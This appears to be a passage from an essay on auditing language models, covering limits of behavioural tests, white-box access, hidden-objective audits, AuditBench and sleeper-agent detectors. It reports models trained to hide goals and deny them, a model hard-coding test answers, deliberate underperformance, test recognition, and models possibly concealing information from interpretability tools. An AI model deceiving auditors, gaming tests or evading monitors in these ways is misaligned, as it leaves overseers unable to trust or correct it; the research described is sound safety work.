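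| Number of possible classifiers | Wrong labels divide the list well | Wrong labels divide it badly | Tester learns only "hit" or "miss" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4 queries | 7 queries | 23 queries |
| About 1.6 million | 20 queries | About 524,000 queries | About 1.6 million queries |

In the first column of results, each test halves the possibilities, as in a game of twenty questions, while in the last column each test rules out only one. Testers of language models don't have a complete list of possible triggers, so these numbers don't apply to their tests. But the calculation is a good reason to record more than whether the model failed, such as unusual wording or a sudden change of tone.

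Other models can do much of the searching. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes training one model to write prompts that produce a chosen behaviour in another, with success rates above 80 per cent. The tester has to name the behaviour first. In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI investigator had to discover hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. It did best with black-box tools, though its success depended on how the behaviour had been trained in.

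Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding a failure doesn't establish how often users will meet it. They estimate the frequency by changing a copy of the model's weights until the failure becomes common, then correcting for the change. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as random sampling. They worked with small models and a fixed prompt, and an outside tester would need access to the weights.

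### From a clean result to a safety claim

Two imaginary models show why conclusions drawn from test results depend on further assumptions. The first is a table that lists every question in a biology test with a correct answer. It gets full marks but can't answer anything else. The second has extensive knowledge of biology, but it recognises every test question and returns the answer of a component that has no knowledge of biology. It fails the test but could still help somebody make a weapon.

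Nobody thinks that current models work like either of these. But the imaginary models' test results would match those of an ordinary expert and an ordinary ignoramus, so the reason for dismissing them has to come from outside the tests, perhaps from knowledge of how training works or experience with similar models on other tasks. People who disagree about that background can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same clean result.

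*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) compares these evaluations with software testing, which can show that a program is correct only on the paths the tests exercise. Even exhaustive testing in one kind of setting may not distinguish two models that behave differently only in another kind.

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) sets out three assumptions that a developer needs to conclude from a model's failure on tests that it lacks a dangerous ability. Suppose a model fails a set of questions about growing viruses, and the developer concludes that it can't help anyone make a biological weapon. This assumes that the testers thought of all the ways the model could help. It also assumes that a model that fails these questions can't help with the real task, even by a route that doesn't require the tested knowledge. Finally, it assumes that the testers adequately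 elicited the model's abilities.

Barnett and Thiergart think developers might be able to justify all three assumptions for misuse by people. The testers would need to understand the threats as well as the likely attackers do, and perhaps to have better means of elicitation. They see no way at present to justify the second and third for harm that a model might do on its own initiative. The model might find a method that no human would think of, or underperform deliberately, and the testers have no human attacker to compare it with.

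The missed-trigger arithmetic applies to a model's behaviour in use only if the test inputs resemble the inputs in use, or the model behaves similarly on both. If either condition holds, 300,000 clean tests support the claim that the model misbehaves on fewer than about 1 in 100,000 inputs in use. Otherwise, they support that rate only for inputs like those in the tests.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions and defend them to outside experts, and to halt development if the defence is inadequate. Disclosure would be useful even to people who reject the halt, because it would show whether a disagreement is about the test results or the assumptions. The halt is a much larger demand, because they think nobody can yet justify some of the assumptions about autonomous models. A regulator who agreed and applied the rule strictly would have to halt development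 of the most capable models even if they passed every test.

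## What examining a model's internals adds

A developer who can't justify those assumptions from test results may find support for them inside the model. The developer can record all the numbers a language model computes on the way to an answer, or change them to see how the output changes. Tolman had no such access to the brains of his rats. Some researchers think this access overcomes the limits of behavioural testing. Others think internal methods have similar limits of their own.

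### The case for more than queries

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare an auditor who can only query a model to someone judging software without being able to read or modify its source code. They argue for also giving auditors white-box access, which by their definition includes fine-tuning the model, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the documentation and the developer's own test results.

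Access to a model's weights helps auditors search for failures. An auditor looking for an input that makes a model explain how to build a weapon can use the weights to calculate which small changes to the input make a harmful answer more likely, instead of trying changes blindly. These searches often produce gibberish that no human tester would think of typing. People without access to a model's weights can get some of the same benefit by searching on open models, which produced several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2.

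An auditor can also disturb the model's internal states directly, without changing the input. This could expose a behaviour whose trigger is too rare to find by sampling, since the auditor needs only a state like the one the trigger would cause. Casper and colleagues think withstanding such disturbances gives stronger assurance than passing ordinary tests, though most of their evidence comes from image models. The result depends on how large a disturbance the auditor allows, because a large enough one could make a harmless model misbehave.

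Another of their examples concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users. An auditor wants to know whether a model's answers depend on the user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only compare the answers the model gives to conservative users with those it gives to liberal users. With access to internal states, the auditor can also try to train a classifier to predict from those states whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the two kinds of user are indistinguishable from the internal states, the model has no basis for answering them differently.

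The logic is sound, but the test will seldom reassure anyone, because a model that can follow a conversation will probably encode the fact that the user mentioned being conservative. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also warns that a classifier's failure to find the information doesn't show it is absent, since a more powerful classifier might find it.

Developers worry that auditors could leak the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run analyses on the developers' servers without copying anything, or having them work on site, as nuclear inspectors do.

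*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that results from such access are guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. This claim is too strong for models that behave differently when they recognise a test. But models harm people through their outputs, so a finding about a model's internal states matters only if it helps to predict those outputs.

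Test recognition has since become a prominent argument for internal access. Apollo Research based its 2026 call for such access on it, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* adds it to older complaints, such as test questions leaking into the training text.

### An audit for a hidden aim

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues made the most direct comparison of auditors with different access to a model. They trained a model to aim at pleasing reward models, the programs that score answers during reinforcement learning, and to conceal that aim. They first trained it on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors, and it also exploited others that it had only read about.

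*AuditBench* recounts that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the aim. Those three had the weights and the training data, while the fourth could only send queries. Between them, the successful teams used prompting, searches of the data, and sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that re-express a model's internal activity as a short list of active features that a person can often interpret.

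That team also lacked the training data, which included documents about the behaviour the auditors were trying to find. The audit therefore can't show how much reading internal states helped and how much reading those documents did. The result supports combining white-box and outside-the-box access. To separate their effects, the organisers would have needed one team that had the data but could only query the model, and another that had the weights but not the data.

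Four teams are also too few to show that access made a difference. If it made none and exactly one team failed, there was still a one in four chance that it would be the team limited to queries.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

The same project introduced a method that doesn't require access to the model's weights. The tester has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal things that training has kept out of its replies. *AuditBench* tried this and other methods on 56 models, with an AI auditor in place of human teams. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and training had made it less likely to admit to the behaviour.

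The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also had one other tool. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues a piece of raw text; a helper model writes the prompts | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages; a helper model writes the prompts | 53.2% |
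| The model has to continue a reply that begins with given words; a helper model writes the prompts | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| A change to the internal states that is meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools reads the model's internal states, though all three require more control over the input than many chat services allow. The honesty tool made the auditing worse because models often reported faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

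Whether the internal tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the models. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and half from example conversations, and each half included models with weaker and stronger training against confessing. With the weaker training, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent for document-trained models and made almost no difference for example-trained ones. With the stronger training, they lowered the rate by 3.5 percentage points for document-trained models and 3.8 for example-trained ones.

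The best black-box tool also succeeded largely because of the documents. A model trained on texts about its own behaviour tends to produce similar texts when it continues raw text, and on the easiest group this tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of runs. On the hardest group, the example-trained models with the stronger training, no tool of either kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points. A model may pick up a habit by accident without seeing any text that describes it, so the hardest group could be the better guide to real audits. The model in Marks and colleagues' audit had learned from documents, so it may have been a fairly easy target.

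Sometimes an internal tool found a good clue that the auditor failed to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the test cases' expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might have done better. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites another 2026 study in which AI auditors got no clear benefit from activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's internal states.

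### Learning that appears inside first

Internal measurements can also detect learning before behaviour changes. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studied small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, so 9 + 7 = 4. Such a network soon gets the sums in its training data right, but for a long time it does hardly better than chance on new ones. Then its score on new sums rises sharply, which researchers call grokking, and the network seems from its answers alone to have suddenly understood addition.

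Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished network does it. It treats each number as an angle. On the 12-hour clock, 9 is 270° and 7 is 210°. Together they make 480°, which is a full turn plus 120°, the angle for 4. The network combines the angles with identities such as

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Once Nanda and colleagues knew which parts of the network did this, they could measure those parts in copies saved earlier in training. For example, they could remove everything except the rotation from a copy and see how well it still predicted the answers. The network first memorised its training sums. The rotation then grew gradually while the score on new sums stayed low, and finally the memorised answers disappeared. Nanda and colleagues don't make the comparison, but a network in the middle of this process resembles Blodgett's unfed rats, since its score doesn't yet reflect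 what it has learned.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes similar findings in language models. In one study, models trained to fill in missing words developed components that follow grammatical relations before their scores on a grammar test improved, and suppressing these components delayed the improvement. In another, models developed components that recall facts while their factual knowledge was at a plateau, and their performance then improved quickly.

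Nearly all of this evidence comes from finding a mechanism in the finished model and then looking for it in earlier copies. Someone watching a new model train doesn't know which mechanism to measure. Because these studies start from abilities that did appear, they also don't show how often a promising structure forms without leading to an ability. The local learning coefficient can be measured without knowing the mechanism. It estimates how much the weights can change without raising the error, and it shifts at about the same time as known developments in training. But researchers have so far matched these shifts to events only afterwards.

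Neuroscientists have recorded early learning in animals too. Drieu and colleagues, who showed by silencing the auditory cortex that mice need it to learn about tones quickly, also followed thousands of cells there for weeks. Five mice learned which of two tones brought water. Three others heard tones without any reward and so provided the untrained comparison that is hard to get for a language model.

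In the mice that were learning, a signal that predicted reward appeared within tens of trials, long before they performed well in rewarded trials. Silencing the cortex when this signal occurred impaired early learning, and the signal faded once the mice became experts. The researchers expect the result to hold in other species, including humans, but they tested only mice (Johns Hopkins, 2025).

The unrewarded trials had already shown early learning without any recordings. The recordings may have shown it sooner, because mice in the 2019 experiment could barely tell the tones apart in their first 500 trials, even when tested without the reward. That comparison is rough, and predicting a reward is different from knowing which tone brings it.

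### Information that is readable but unused

The mice also illustrate the main objection to internal classifiers, which is that information can be present without affecting behaviour. Drieu and colleagues could tell from the auditory cortex which tone a mouse was hearing on the first day of training, and this never became easier as the mice learned. Being able to identify the tone therefore doesn't show whether a mouse has learned what it means. In four expert mice, silencing this cortex did not affect performance, even though the tone could still be identified from its activity.

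A classifier trained on a language model's internal states can mislead in the same way. It may rely on information that is left over from an earlier step and that the model never uses again. This problem may also apply to Gekhman and colleagues' classifier, which recognised correct answers that models didn't give.

A powerful classifier may also learn the task itself instead of detecting what the model has learned. To check for this, researchers train the same kind of classifier on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy with real labels. If the classifier scores 92 per cent with real labels and 88 per cent with random ones, most of its success comes from its own ability to fit patterns.

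Researchers can reply to the objection by intervening. If a classifier reads some information along a direction w in the model's internal state h, they can remove that direction:

h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

For instance, if h = (3, 4) and w = (1, 0), then h′ = (0, 4). The model then continues its computation from the altered state. If it gets much worse at a task, it was probably using the component that researchers removed. Researchers can also copy this component from one prompt into another and see whether the output changes accordingly.

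Refusals are a well-studied case. Arditi and colleagues (2024) averaged a model's internal states over prompts it refused and over prompts it answered, then subtracted one average from the other. Adding or removing the resulting direction strongly changed how often the model refused. This is much better evidence than a classifier's accuracy that the direction reflects a real inner state rather than a convenient summary of behaviour.

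A negative result from an intervention is inconclusive, much like a failed prompt, because the model may hold a second copy of the removed information or reach the answer by another route. A positive result can mislead because the alteration may affect several things at once or produce the behaviour by a route the model doesn't normally take. A direction found with one set of prompts often works less well on others.

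### What the auditor has to know beforehand

Researchers normally need internal states labelled as deceptive or honest to train a classifier for deception. Those labels come from behaviour, or from instructions to behave in a certain way, so they won't cover a kind of deception that nobody has recognised.

MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) found a partial way around this with the sleeper agents, whose trigger was the year 2024. They recorded the models' internal states when the answer to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" was yes and when it was no. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction and measured how far other prompts moved the models along it. A randomly chosen prompt with the trigger scored higher than a randomly chosen one without it more than 99 per cent of the time, although they had used no prompts containing the trigger to find the direction.

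They could calculate that figure only because they knew the trigger. An auditor with an unfamiliar model could build the same detector but would have no confirmed cases to check it on. Srivastava's calculation in favour of internal access also assumes that the classifier's accuracy is known. The sleeper agents may also have been unusually easy to detect. MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that the models' triggered and ordinary states were so far apart that many directions would have separated them.

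The detector also responds only when the trigger is in the prompt, so it can't rule out a trigger before the model is used. It is better suited to monitoring a model in use, where false alarms become a problem. If a trigger appears in 10 of a million daily prompts and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms a day.

The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' game distrusted their classifier partly because it was hard to check. After the game, when the answers were known, several internal methods looked promising, including classifiers trained specifically on underperformance. Taylor and colleagues don't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

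A classifier also detects only what its makers thought to look for, so one trained to recognise lies will not detect a loyalty to a foreign government. Sparse autoencoders partly solve this, because they list whatever features are active and nobody has to choose a target in advance. One of the *AuditBench* models was sceptical of AI regulation when users discussed particular laws. Plain chat exposed this in 1 of 16 runs, chat plus a sparse autoencoder in 8, and two of the black-box tools in 15 each.

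Examining a model's internals still requires someone to choose the prompts and decide which features to investigate. The autoencoder in *AuditBench* was run on 50 general prompts, so a feature that activates only in response to a rare trigger would not have appeared on its list. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a hypothetical safety team that examines the thousand features most relevant to malice and misses one that contributes to deception but has a harmless-sounding description.

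### Interpretability in late 2026

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey published in November 2026, recommends internal methods as one safeguard among several. These methods explain only a fraction of what a model does, and the detailed ones need a lot of computing power. Building an interpretable substitute for part of a model with nine billion weights can take thousands of hours of processing on specialised chips. The substitute may also produce the same outputs through a different mechanism, so failing to find a mechanism for deception in it doesn't rule one out in the original.

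Even small networks have been hard to explain completely. In 2023 researchers published an account of how networks learn a family of operations that includes modular addition. A second group argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and proposed another, and a third group showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Newer tools that describe internal states in ordinary language may reconstruct the model's input and guess an explanation from it, without analysing the states themselves.

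Capable models might also learn to keep information in forms these methods can't read, especially if developers publish the methods or use them routinely. The survey compares this to models learning to recognise tests. If this happens, internal readings will need the same kind of checking as behaviour in a test the model may have recognised.

The survey advises auditors to state how much of a model they examined. For example, they should report that they found no mechanism for deception in the 10% of components that most influence the output, not that none exists. A tester with a run of clean results has a formula for what the tests might have missed, but an auditor has no such formula for what the unexamined components might contain.
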